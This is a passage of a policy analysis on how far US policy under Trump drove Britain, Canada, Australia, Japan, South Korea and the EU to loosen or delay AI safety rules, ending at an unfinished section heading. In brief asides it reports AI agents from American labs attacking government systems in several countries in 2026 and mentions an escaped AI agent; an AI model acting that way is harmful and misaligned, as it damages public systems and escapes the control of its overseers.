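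An international agreement is the standard remedy for regulatory competition, because no country loses companies to a neighbor with the same rules. But the country with the loosest rules and the most companies has to join, and the United States has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI. If Britain waits for American consent, it gives Washington a veto over a British law, even though Washington hasn't asked for one.

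### Canada

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of high-impact systems. It spent most of the next two and a half years in a parliamentary committee, where critics complained that the government had consulted too few people and left the important definitions for later.

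The bill lapsed on January 6, 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament. This had a weak connection to US policy, because Trudeau's finance minister had resigned three weeks earlier in a dispute partly over how to prepare for Trump's tariffs. But the dispute had nothing to do with AI, and Trudeau's government was already deeply unpopular.

Canada's government changed its tone on AI regulation after the April 2025 election. Mark Carney appointed the country's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said in his first speech in June that Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" (Global News, *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*, 2025). BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* described this as a shift from the previous government, though Solomon also said that regulation should make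 sure the AI "horse doesn't kick people in the face."

Solomon was unusually open about comparing Canada with other countries. He said that neither the United States nor China wanted any constraints on AI, and told The Logic (2025), a Canadian business publication, that "Canada can't regulate alone to stifle innovation," but that it couldn't have "the Wild West" either. Geist had made almost exactly the same competition argument a few weeks earlier. Solomon's remarks are good evidence of what he believed, or at least of what he thought an audience of technology executives wanted to hear.

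Solomon still wanted some regulation. He told BetaKit that Ottawa was deciding which parts of the old act to keep, and that he wanted rules that were "light, tight, [and] right." paNOW, a Saskatchewan news site, reported that by the end of 2025 he planned a new privacy bill with measures on children and deepfakes but without the wide-ranging AI rules.

In 2026 Solomon's tone changed again. In February a gunman's attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, led to an outcry over OpenAI, which had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. In September Solomon promised a technology regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*, 2026). A week later he said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (paNOW, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026).

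Canada's concrete steps since then have been international and voluntary. In November it joined a declaration on AI safety that critics said lacked enforcement power, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* (2026). One critic told the outlet to ask the families in Tumbler Ridge how well the industry's voluntary standards worked. Carney and Solomon have also been promoting a "global technology stability board," according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Like Burnham's compact, such a board would let Canada regulate alongside other countries.

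### Australia

Australia's reversal was the sharpest of the five. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers would have had to test their systems, manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. In November a Senate committee went further and recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses across the economy.

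On December 2, 2025, fifteen months after proposing the guardrails, the government published its *National AI Plan* (2025), which relies on existing laws instead. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall called this "a major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (2025). They summarized the government as arguing that current law is sufficient and that small changes can address any particular harms. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* described the light approach as "seemingly designed to accelerate investment and innovation."

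American influence could explain the timing, but so could several domestic events. After the election of May 2025, the prime minister dropped Ed Husic, the minister who had proposed the guardrails, from the cabinet in a dispute between party factions. In August, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic reform, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. The plan's conclusion that existing law would be enough closely follows the commission's reasoning.

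Competition probably mattered, but more over data centers than labs. Australia has no frontier lab to lose. It wanted investment, and in June 2025 Amazon had announced A$20 billion for Australian data centers. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* groups the plan with those of other governments that had moved from safety toward economics, and lists attracting investment among the plan's main aims.

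Fear of the United States is a poor explanation for Australia's decision to drop the AI guardrails. Eight days after publishing its AI plan, Australia began enforcing a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which mostly affects American companies. A government trying to avoid trouble with the United States would have been more likely to drop that ban than the guardrails, which American officials had hardly mentioned.

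Australia also created an AI Safety Institute to test models and share information about risks. In April 2026, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) cited the plan in reply to the senators. The subject became harder to avoid later that year when, according to Breese, AI agents from American labs attacked government systems in several countries, including Australia.

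### Japan

Japan's AI law reflects a decision made before the American reversal under Trump, but it is easily mistaken for a response to him. Parliament passed it in May 2025, four months after the reversal, and its title is about promoting research and use, which sounds like the American approach. The law asks companies to cooperate with the government and lets officials investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, but it contains no fines.

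But the Japanese government had largely settled on this design before Trump took office. In February 2024, a team in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had proposed a stricter design, under which the government would designate the developers of the largest models, require them to test for dangers and report the results, and penalize those that refused. Many of these duties resembled the voluntary promises that American labs had made to Biden's White House in July 2023, so arguably the stricter design copied US policy and the later one did not.

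A Japanese government panel took over in August 2024. In a draft report published in late December, the panel preferred existing laws and voluntary measures, and the cabinet approved a bill along those lines in February 2025. The panel worried that Japan was falling behind in developing and using AI, and that the public distrusted the technology. In the government's survey for 2023, fewer than one in ten Japanese said they had used generative AI.

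Trump had already won the election when the panel published its draft, and he had promised to repeal Biden's order. The panel may have taken that into account, but it had been meeting for three months by then, and Japan has long preferred guidelines to penalties for new technology. The cabinet adopted the first plan under the law in December 2025, and the plan again emphasized catching up.

### South Korea

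South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act the same week the Japanese panel published its draft, seven weeks after Trump's election. Korea had domestic reasons to regulate AI. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* connects the law to social harms such as AI-generated sexual images, mostly of underage girls.

The pressure to weaken South Korea's AI law came afterwards, mainly from Korean business. In June 2025 Koreans elected Lee Jae-myung, who had promised to make the country one of the world's top three in AI. By September some in the industry and parliament wanted to suspend the law's duties before they took effect. The science ministry refused but offered a grace period on fines (Yoo 2025, *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*). When the law took effect on January 22, 2026, the grace period covered investigations as well as fines and was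 to last at least a year (Yoo 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*).

IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the grace period took away the law's force. It quotes ministry documents that describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium," and notes that the government changed the name of the committee that oversees the law from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee. The penalties were already small. Failing to label AI-generated content can bring a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,400), according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. The EU AI Act's maximum fine for general-purpose models is at least €15 million, several hundred times as much.

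The safety duties for large models are narrow too. They start at 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

The duties in the Korean law are in force, so a company that ignores them is breaking the law even if it isn't fined. The International Trade Administration, an American agency that advises exporters, tells them that the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines except in exceptional cases, and that larger foreign companies may need a Korean representative. Korea can also start enforcing its law much more easily than a government like Britain's, which would have to pass one first.

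The ministry planned a task force from February 2026 to consider revisions, according to Chambers and Partners' *Recent regulatory trends in AI industry*. The grace period cannot end before January 2027. A long extension would suggest that IAPP was right.

### How much of this the United States caused

The timing rules out American policy as the cause of some of these changes but not others. Canada's bill lapsed and Japan's panel chose a light law before Trump's inauguration. Britain's delay, Canada's change of tone, Australia's retreat and Korea's grace period all came within a year after it. All of these changes weakened or delayed AI rules, and none of the five governments adopted a stricter plan in 2025. That pattern would be mildly surprising if each government had decided independently.

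The similar policy shifts in the five countries are only mild evidence of US influence, because their governments also shared worries that they would have had under a different American president. Most had slow productivity growth, and all of them saw AI as a way to raise it. Their companies complained about compliance, and governments with no leading AI lab of their own feared being left behind.

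Ministers' stated reasons vary more than their policies. Solomon in Canada openly cited other countries' refusal to regulate, and the British reports mention both Trump and competition for AI companies. Australia and Japan cited the state of their own laws and economies, while Korea said it wanted to give companies time to prepare. The evidence that competition shaped policy is therefore good for Canada and Britain and weaker for Australia. Domestic reasons are enough to explain the policies of Japan and Korea, though they don't rule out some outside influence.

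The pattern also resembles Duane Swank's finding on corporate taxes. The three countries that gave up or postponed binding rules after January 2025, Britain, Canada and Australia, have lightly coordinated market economies. Korea, whose government coordinates industry more, kept its law. Five countries are far too few to test the idea, and Germany can't be used as a comparison because it is bound by the EU's AI Act.

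Imitation is harder to find, and if allied governments were copying American language, they did so inconsistently. Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI institute in February 2025, before the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own in June. Australia chose the name AI Safety Institute that November, when the word had been out of favor in Washington for most of a year, and Canada and Korea kept "safety" in the names of their institutes.

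Competition alone can't explain what happened in the autumn of 2026 either. Britain tabled its amendment and Solomon promised his regulator while American labs still had no federal duty to submit their models for testing. The competitive disadvantage of regulating without the United States had not shrunk, so something else, most likely the attacks by AI agents, had made ministers more willing to accept it.

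## How far US pressure explains the delay of the EU AI Act

On July 27, 2026, a year and a half after Trump returned to office, an amending law postponed most of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems by sixteen months. These duties, the main part of the most extensive AI law in any allied country, had been due to begin six days later. PISM's *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, a Polish think tank analysis, says the EU adopted the amending law under pressure from the United States and American technology companies. Internet Policy Review's *Deregulatory avant-garde* attributes it to small member states that had doubted the EU's digital laws from the start, and criticizes journalists for focusing only on the US, Germany and big tech. Other explanations cite European companies, missing technical standards, unprepared national authorities, or the European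 Parliament elected in 2024.

### From the Draghi report to the amending law

The campaign to loosen European regulation began while Joe Biden was president. Mario Draghi's report of September 2024 argued that Europe had missed the digital revolution, that its productivity gap with the United States was widening, and that regulation was partly to blame. The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America* describes the amendments as the Commission's answer to Draghi. It also argues that Draghi was wrong about regulation, citing Anu Bradford's view that the gap has deeper causes, such as the lack of a real single market for digital services. The Commission could still have acted on Draghi's diagnosis even if it was mistaken.

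The European Commission's *A Simpler and Faster Europe* (February 2025) turned Draghi's advice into a program that promised lighter burdens on business. The paper is dated February 11, the day of Vance's speech in Paris, so the speech can't have prompted it. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that became the amending law, begins by citing this paper.

The Commission dropped its AI liability proposal the same week. The 2022 draft would have helped people sue over harm done by AI. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presumed that the company's fault had caused the damage. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the withdrawal was meant to cut bureaucracy and make Europe more competitive, and the EU denied any American influence, according to Digital Watch's *EU denies US influence over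 AI regulation rollback*. In its work program, the Commission gave a different reason, that it foresaw no agreement on the text. This is plausible, since the draft had made little progress in over two years and a new product liability law already covered software. The Commission may also have wanted to please the new administration, but no American demand for the withdrawal is on record.

By May the AI Act itself was open for revision. According to Table.Briefings' *Commission on the AI Act* (2025), a Commission spokesperson said all options were under consideration, though the duties on general-purpose models would start in August as planned. In June Virkkunen told ministers she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were late.

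On July 3 more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered the next day, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." Several EU countries had also been asking for a pause, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025).

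By September, the Commission had narrowed its refusal to pause the Act. Yvo Volman, a Commission official, told the European Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was off the table, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*. He avoided a question about whether that also ruled out pausing parts of the Act, according to IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting*. A week later Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said she opposed stopping the clock at all, according to CADE's *European competition chief says she does not support ‘stop-the-clock’ moves*, so the Commission was evidently divided.

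The Commission seems to have decided on the delay late. On November 7 the Financial Times described a draft with a one-year grace period for companies that broke the high-risk rules (republished as The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act*, 2025). Three days later Table.Briefings' *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported a draft that did not change the timetable for AI. The proposal the Commission published on November 19 had a longer delay than the one the Financial Times had described.

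National governments took up the proposal quickly and had largely agreed on the new dates by mid-December, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU governments set to confirm AI Act 'high-risk' pause with minimal changes*. A dispute over AI in products that already have their own safety laws delayed a deal past April, according to Mondaq's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Negotiators reached a deal on May 7, and Parliament approved the text on June 16. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the governments' approval to June 29. The EU published the law on July 24, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

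### What the law changed and what it kept

The table compares the original Act with the Commission's proposal and with the final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Subject | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | Once standards or guidance are ready, and by December 2027 at the latest | December 2027 |
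| High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | The same, by August 2028 at the latest | August 2028 |
| Public registration of systems that a company decides are not high-risk after all | Required | Dropped | Required, with a shorter form |
| Teaching staff about AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Governments encourage it | Companies must take measures to support it |
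| Marking AI-generated content | August 2026 | Until February 2027 for existing systems | Until December 2026 for existing systems |
| AI that makes sexual images without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Same dates | Same dates |

The postponement has some permanent effects. A company that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay extends it to systems launched during the additional sixteen months.

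The law changes more than the Act's deadlines. It narrows the definition of a "safety component", so that AI used in a machine only for convenience or efficiency no longer makes the machine high-risk, unless the AI's failure would endanger people. It takes industrial machinery out of most of the Act and leaves the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law. It also simplifies paperwork and lowers maximum fines for "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office also gained clearer powers to inspect companies, remotely and on site.

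*A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a consultants' study for the European Parliament's consumer protection committee, separates administrative simplification from more substantive changes in the wider package. Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of "deregulation"* reports that the study found a tendency to weaken both data protection and the supervision of AI. Late standards can explain a later date, but not a permanently narrower definition.

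### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | When the delay should come | Which rules should move | Who should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pressure | Soon after American threats | Duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American labs | American officials |
| European industry | After companies complain | Duties on European manufacturers, banks and employers | European companies and their governments |
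| Late standards | Once the standards miss their deadline | High-risk duties, which rely on the standards | Officials who have to apply the Act |
| Unprepared national authorities | After the August 2025 deadline for naming them | Everything those authorities enforce | Governments that are behind |
| New majority in Parliament | After the June 2024 elections | More than the Commission proposed to cut | Parties on the right |

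These explanations can all be partly true. A late standard gives a government a reason to postpone a law, and lobbying or a foreign threat may make it more willing to do so.

### The timing

The Commission's public position changed between July 4 and November 19, 2025, but so much else happened in those months that the timing alone can't show why. Many countries missed the August 2 deadline for naming national authorities. The EU and the US issued their trade statement on August 21, and four days later Trump threatened tariffs and chip limits over digital rules. On September 16, Draghi said in a speech that the Act's early stages, including the code for general-purpose models, had gone reasonably smoothly, and that the EU should pause the high-risk stage until it better understood the drawbacks.

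*Digital Omnibus*, a commentary from the Estonian university TalTech, argues that internal politics alone can't explain the Commission's change of course, and dates that change to spring 2025, when Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs. The tariffs may have added urgency, but the Commission had launched its simplification program two months earlier, and the Draghi report came out before Trump's election.

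The delay was also less of a reversal of the July refusal than it seems, because Virkkunen had already left open the possibility of a delay in June. When Regnier announced the refusal, the general-purpose duties were four weeks away, and any hint of a pause would have encouraged the labs to stop preparing for them. The Commission may have been defending the August 2025 date while still undecided about August 2026.

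The Commission rushed the proposal because, without a new law by August 2026, the high-risk duties would have taken effect. Some critics instead take the haste as a sign of outside pressure. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying the amendments were "technical in nature". PISM also faults it for skipping required public consultations. That seems too harsh, because the proposal reports 718 responses to consultations in spring 2025, another 513 to a call for evidence that autumn, and a separate survey of small companies.

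### Which rules moved

The amending law did not change the duties on general-purpose models or their dates, which suggests that Washington did not dictate the amendments. If it had, those duties should have been the first to be removed, partly because the only American letter known to have opposed a specific European AI safety measure was about the Code of Practice for those models. ComplexDiscovery noted after the final vote that the AI Office would still take on its full enforcement role on August 2.

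The law even widened that office's role to cover most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission estimated that the expansion, as first proposed, would need 53 staff, 15 of them moved from other posts. The change burdens the labs but also has an advantage for them, since many companies would rather deal with one regulator in Brussels than 27 national ones. The ban on sexual deepfakes is harder to see as a concession to Washington. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links it to the scandal over X's chatbot, Grok.

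One obscure change does point the other way. The original Act let the Commission approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. The amending law removes that power, though the labs can still use their code to show compliance. The preamble presents the removal as tidying up, and it would be a very small gain for the administration, which had opposed adopting the code as it then stood.

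In March 2025, some members of the European Parliament suspected that the Commission was softening the AI Act's code of practice to win favor with Trump, according to Fortune (2025). The change of president seems to have influenced the labs less than those members feared. That May, an EU official working on the code said there was no sense that American companies were "pulling back because of a change in the administration" (Euronews, 2025).

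The European industry explanation also does not easily account for the survival of the general-purpose duties. The chief executives had asked for those duties to be paused as well, and Mistral, which signed the letter, has to comply with them. If European companies could get whatever delay they wanted, it would have been longer and covered more duties.

Late standards explain better than US pressure why the EU delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. A harmonized standard turns a vague legal duty, such as making a system "robust", into tests that an engineer can carry out. Once the EU publishes a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies had agreed to deliver the AI standards by April 2025 but missed that deadline. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI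 Systems* (2026) found the set still incomplete in January 2026. Developers of general-purpose models didn't need these standards because they already had the Code of Practice.

The unpreparedness of national authorities can't have been decisive, or the EU would have postponed all the rules they enforce. It would also explain why the general-purpose duties weren't postponed, since the Commission enforces those itself. But national authorities enforce the bans on certain uses and most of the transparency duties. The bans stayed in force, and the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine began on schedule in August 2026. The only transparency delay was four months for marking content from existing systems, which the preamble attributes to companies' need to adapt.

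Pressure from European industry best explains the changes unrelated to standards. Taking machinery out of most of the Act helps European machine builders, many of them German. The relief for small mid-caps goes to companies far smaller than Google or OpenAI. American officials had no obvious reason to ask for either change.

PISM objects that the delay still mainly benefits the largest American providers, whose models it says dominate high-risk uses. American companies that sell hiring or credit-scoring software do benefit, but so do the European banks, hospitals and employers that use such software, because the high-risk chapter imposes duties on users as well as sellers. A company can also benefit from a delay it did nothing to cause.

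### How much delay the standards needed

The European Commission weakened its own case for the delay in *Omnibus VII* (2025), a paper it prepared for national governments. The paper pointed out that standards are voluntary and that companies can meet the high-risk duties without them. Late standards therefore made compliance slower and more expensive, but not impossible. The Commission was also preparing guidelines for companies to use until the standards were ready, and could have tried to finish them by August 2026.

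By a rough calculation, the standards can account for ten of the sixteen months of delay. In October 2025 the standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties for listed uses would have started six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready. Confirmation in December 2026 would have meant a start in June 2027, ten months after the original date. The other six months can be read as a margin for further slippage or as a concession to industry. Governments and Parliament then replaced the link to the standards with fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but rule out an early start.

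It is almost normal for European product safety laws to start late, and the EU had delayed one before without anything like Trump's tariff threats. In March 2023, it gave makers of medical devices until 2027 or 2028 to meet a new safety law because too few bodies were approved to certify their products.

### Who wanted the delay

Most of the recorded requests for a delay came from Europe. The Commission discussed its simplification plans with governments in June and September 2025. On the eve of the proposal, France and Germany supported simpler digital rules at a summit in Berlin, where Germany's digital minister hoped for "a big bold step" (Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025)). According to PISM, Poland and Denmark also favored deregulation. Denmark chaired the governments' talks that autumn, and in a working paper for the Council of the EU it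 attributed the plan to extend the deadlines to the wishes of "the Commission, Member States and European companies".

These governments had their own reasons not to list US pressure among their motives. But if the US had been the main force behind the delay, it would be odd for so many of them to have asked for it openly and for their own companies' sake. Internet Policy Review's emphasis on small states is also partly justified, since a proposal backed only by Paris and Berlin would have met more resistance. But small states were not necessarily in charge, because changes such as the machinery exemption match German interests at least as well.

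American companies wanted a delay too. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal with lobbying papers and finds close matches. DigitalEurope, a trade association, had asked that the high-risk duties not apply until at least twelve months after the standards were published. CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, wanted to tie the whole Act to the standards in a similar way. DigitalEurope and Dot Europe, another association, had also asked for an end to the registration duty that the Commission then proposed to drop.

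The comparison shows that the Commission gave these lobbies much of what they wanted, but it doesn't show which of them persuaded the Commission. DigitalEurope represents European manufacturers as well as all the largest American technology companies, so a sentence in its paper could have come from either group. Meta's request to pause the whole Act failed. The campaigners published their analysis in January 2026, before governments and Parliament restored the registration duty.

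The demands on record from American officials concern laws other than the AI Act. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* notes that the Commission's package left the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act unchanged, and that Virkkunen opened three investigations of cloud services under the Digital Markets Act the day before she presented the package. Howard Lutnick dismissed the package when European officials presented it on November 24, and wanted those two laws changed in return for lower metal tariffs. *Thrown under the omnibus*, from the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, concludes that Brussels had tried to appease Washington and failed.

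The Commission more likely prepared the package for European reasons and then tried to get some diplomatic use out of it. ECFR may be right that the Commission hoped for some credit from the US, but officials who had set out to win lower tariffs would probably have offered something Lutnick wanted. The US administration was complaining about fines on Google and Apple, while the package delayed rules on hiring software. By the Commission's own estimate, the AI amendments would save companies and public bodies at most €433 million.

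### The new Parliament

The 2024 elections moved the European Parliament to the right, and the center-right European People's Party can now pass laws with parties further right instead of with the Social Democrats. It did so on corporate sustainability rules in November 2025. Far-right parties also quickly supported the AI proposal, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, while the Social Democrats called the package unacceptable deregulation.

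The final vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Parties from the center right to the far right hold about 380 of the 720 seats, so at least about 40 of the votes in favor came from other members. The law would have passed even if everyone who abstained had voted against it. The new Parliament also didn't cut more than the Commission overall. The final text made larger cuts on machinery, but it kept the registration duty and added two bans.

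The elections could still have mattered earlier, because the Commission avoids proposing laws it expects to be voted down, and a friendlier Parliament made this one safer to propose. That would explain why the Commission was willing to reopen a law that Parliament had passed by 523 votes to 46 only twenty months before. A friendlier Parliament doesn't explain the choice of rules or the dates.

### The contacts with Washington

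The best evidence for American influence is a single remark in the Financial Times report of November 7, in which an unnamed senior EU official said Brussels had been "engaging" with Washington about changing the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act. The paper also described a fear in Brussels of provoking Trump into retaliation. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report (Sultan 2025, *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act*).

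"Engaging" could mean that American officials proposed changes and the Commission took them up, or that the Commission told the officials what it was already planning, as trading partners routinely do. Neither side has published a record of the conversations, so there is no way to trace an amendment to an American request.

The Commission answered the same day. Regnier said it was hearing concerns "from the industry and from our member states", and that the EU listens to others but a third country has no say in its decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025). His denial is weak evidence, because the Commission would have said much the same whether or not it had given way. The paper for national governments is slightly better evidence, since the Commission marked it for restricted circulation. In it, the Commission defends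 the delay at length on administrative grounds and doesn't mention the United States, though it would be unlikely to admit to US pressure in a presentation to 27 governments.

### How much each explanation carries

Late standards are the main reason for the postponement itself. They explain why the EU delayed the high-risk duties but kept the general-purpose ones, and they account for about ten of the sixteen months. Pressure from European companies and governments explains most of the rest, including the permanent cuts and the decision to respond to late standards with a delay when the Commission had other options. The missing national authorities strengthened the case for waiting. The new Parliament made the proposal safer to launch but influenced its contents less.

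American pressure was probably a minor cause. It may have weakened the Commission's resistance to a delay in the autumn of 2025, when a delay that pleased European industry might also have calmed a trade dispute. A reasonable guess is that there was an 80% chance the EU would have postponed the high-risk duties by at least ten months even without American threats. This estimate will remain uncertain while contacts with the US administration are private. Evidence that the US asked for a later high-risk date before November 2025 would lower it considerably.

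The United States mattered more as a competitor than as a source of pressure. Draghi argued for lighter rules on the grounds that Europe was falling behind the American economy, and European officials repeated this argument throughout. But he made it while Biden's order on AI was still in force, so he was responding to American companies' success rather than to a change in American policy.

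## Whether allies also follow when Washington favours safety

Most changes to allied AI rules since January 2025 have loosened or delayed them, as one would expect if allies were following Trump. But for eighteen months before that, the Biden administration asked for more caution. If allies simply follow Washington, they should have tightened their rules in 2023 and 2024, and the new state laws and the new Congress should now give them reasons to do so again.

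### Who moved first in 2023 and 2024

Several allies had started work on AI safety before Washington did. The EU published its draft AI Act in April 2021. In April 2023 Britain announced a £100 million taskforce on the most capable models, and the taskforce became its AI Safety Institute that November. In May 2023 the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and began a joint process on AI. Later that month Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission called for a voluntary code that companies could follow until the AI Act applied. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the Bletchley summit in June.

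On July 21, 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would let outsiders help test their models before release, protect unreleased models from theft, and share information about risks. The administration said it had consulted 20 other governments about the text of these commitments, so some allies knew about them in advance and may have influenced them.

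| Initiative | Who started it | The American part |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | United States | Negotiated them with the companies |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Japan, which chaired the G7, with the EU pressing for a code | Helped write it, drawing on the July commitments |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Britain | Signed the declaration and announced its own institute |
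| Seoul safety commitments, May 2024 | Britain and South Korea | Nine of the 16 companies that signed were American |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | United States, after Britain had set up the first institute | Announced the network and hosted its first meeting |

The United States clearly led on two of the five, and none of the five imposed a legal duty on AI labs. Biden's executive order of October 2023 legally required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, so it is a better case for judging whether allies copy strict American policy.

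A few proposals in allied countries seem to have borrowed from Biden's AI policy. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, said that a Labour government would make AI companies share their test results, three months after Biden had done so by executive order. Japan's plan for binding duties, from the same month and later abandoned, resembled the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House in July 2023. But both ideas were losing support before Trump took office. The British government of the day didn't follow Biden at all. Four days before the order, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

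The order may also have influenced how other governments decide which models to regulate. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Less than six weeks later, EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 for systemic risk, though they had been discussing computing power as a criterion before the order. South Korea later chose 10^26. If South Korea took this figure from the order, following a US safety policy led it to cover fewer models than it would have by following the EU.

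### Why strict policy travels less well

The Biden administration mostly offered allies help and cooperation. The American and British AI safety institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together, and later that year they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A government could join such work without passing a law and could stay out without risking tariffs. Trump's officials, by contrast, have threatened tariffs, limits on chip exports and visa bans over rules they dislike.

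Such arrangements are also easy to leave. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty at home. The United States could then refuse to sign statements or back joint reports without breaking any obligation to its allies.

Competition works differently in the two directions as well. Take again the invented company that was deciding whether to leave Canada for the United States. It stays as long as

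Canadian compliance cost ≤ American compliance cost + cost of moving.

A cut in the cost of complying with American rules can therefore force Canada to loosen its own rules or lose the company, but a rise doesn't force Canada to change anything. If moving costs €5 million a year and the American compliance cost goes up from €6 million to €10 million, Canada's rules can cost the company up to €15 million a year before it leaves, instead of €11 million. Stricter American rules give an ally room to tighten its own but no reason to, so that room matters only where voters or ministers already want stricter rules, as many in Britain and Canada now do.

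American companies have also had little reason to ask for stricter laws abroad. They complain to the White House about fines and testing duties in Europe, but they don't lobby against Australia's decision to drop its guardrails. That could change if they faced strict laws at home. After Congress made it a crime in 1977 for American companies to bribe foreign officials, those companies complained of losing contracts to foreign rivals that could still pay bribes. Washington spent years pressing other rich countries to adopt the same ban, and they agreed to a treaty in 1997. The United States exported this stricter rule largely because its own companies wanted their competitors to bear the same burden.

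The parallel with AI is imperfect because the labs' main foreign rivals are Chinese, and a tougher British or Canadian law wouldn't bind those rivals in China. American officials would have a stronger motive to press allies for stricter rules if a lab could escape American testing by training its models in an allied country. They pressed the Dutch over chipmaking machines to close a similar gap. Washington can therefore use pressure to tighten allies' rules as well as loosen them, but it has not yet had a strict AI law of its own to protect.

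### State laws

Three US states have AI safety laws. California's came first, in September 2025, followed by New York's and then Illinois's, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes their definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. OpenAI has endorsed the approach as the basis for a national standard and calls this "reverse federalism".

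The Illinois law is the strictest of the three. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. From January 2027, developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and pay an independent auditor to check every year that they follow it. The EU's AI Act doesn't require such a yearly audit for general-purpose models.

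Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the California and New York laws with parts of the AI Act because all generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. The penalties differ much more. Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while a lab with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million under the AI Act's 3% limit.

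A US state cannot impose tariffs or negotiate treaties, so these laws can influence allies only through the companies and by example. A lab can reuse its Illinois risk plan in London or Tokyo with almost no extra work, just as it can reuse tests it ran for the EU. British and Japanese officials can also read whatever the lab publishes. But they have no right to the incident reports, which go to the state. Illinois will not publish its first summary of those reports until 2029, and the summary will not name companies. To learn about an escaped AI agent within 72 hours, the British government still needs its own law or a cooperative lab.

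The state laws may not last in their present form, because the Justice Department could challenge them in court and Congress could override them. Illinois has partly prepared for this by letting developers follow a federal regime instead, if the state finds that regime at least as strict and it requires independent audits.

### Congress and the president

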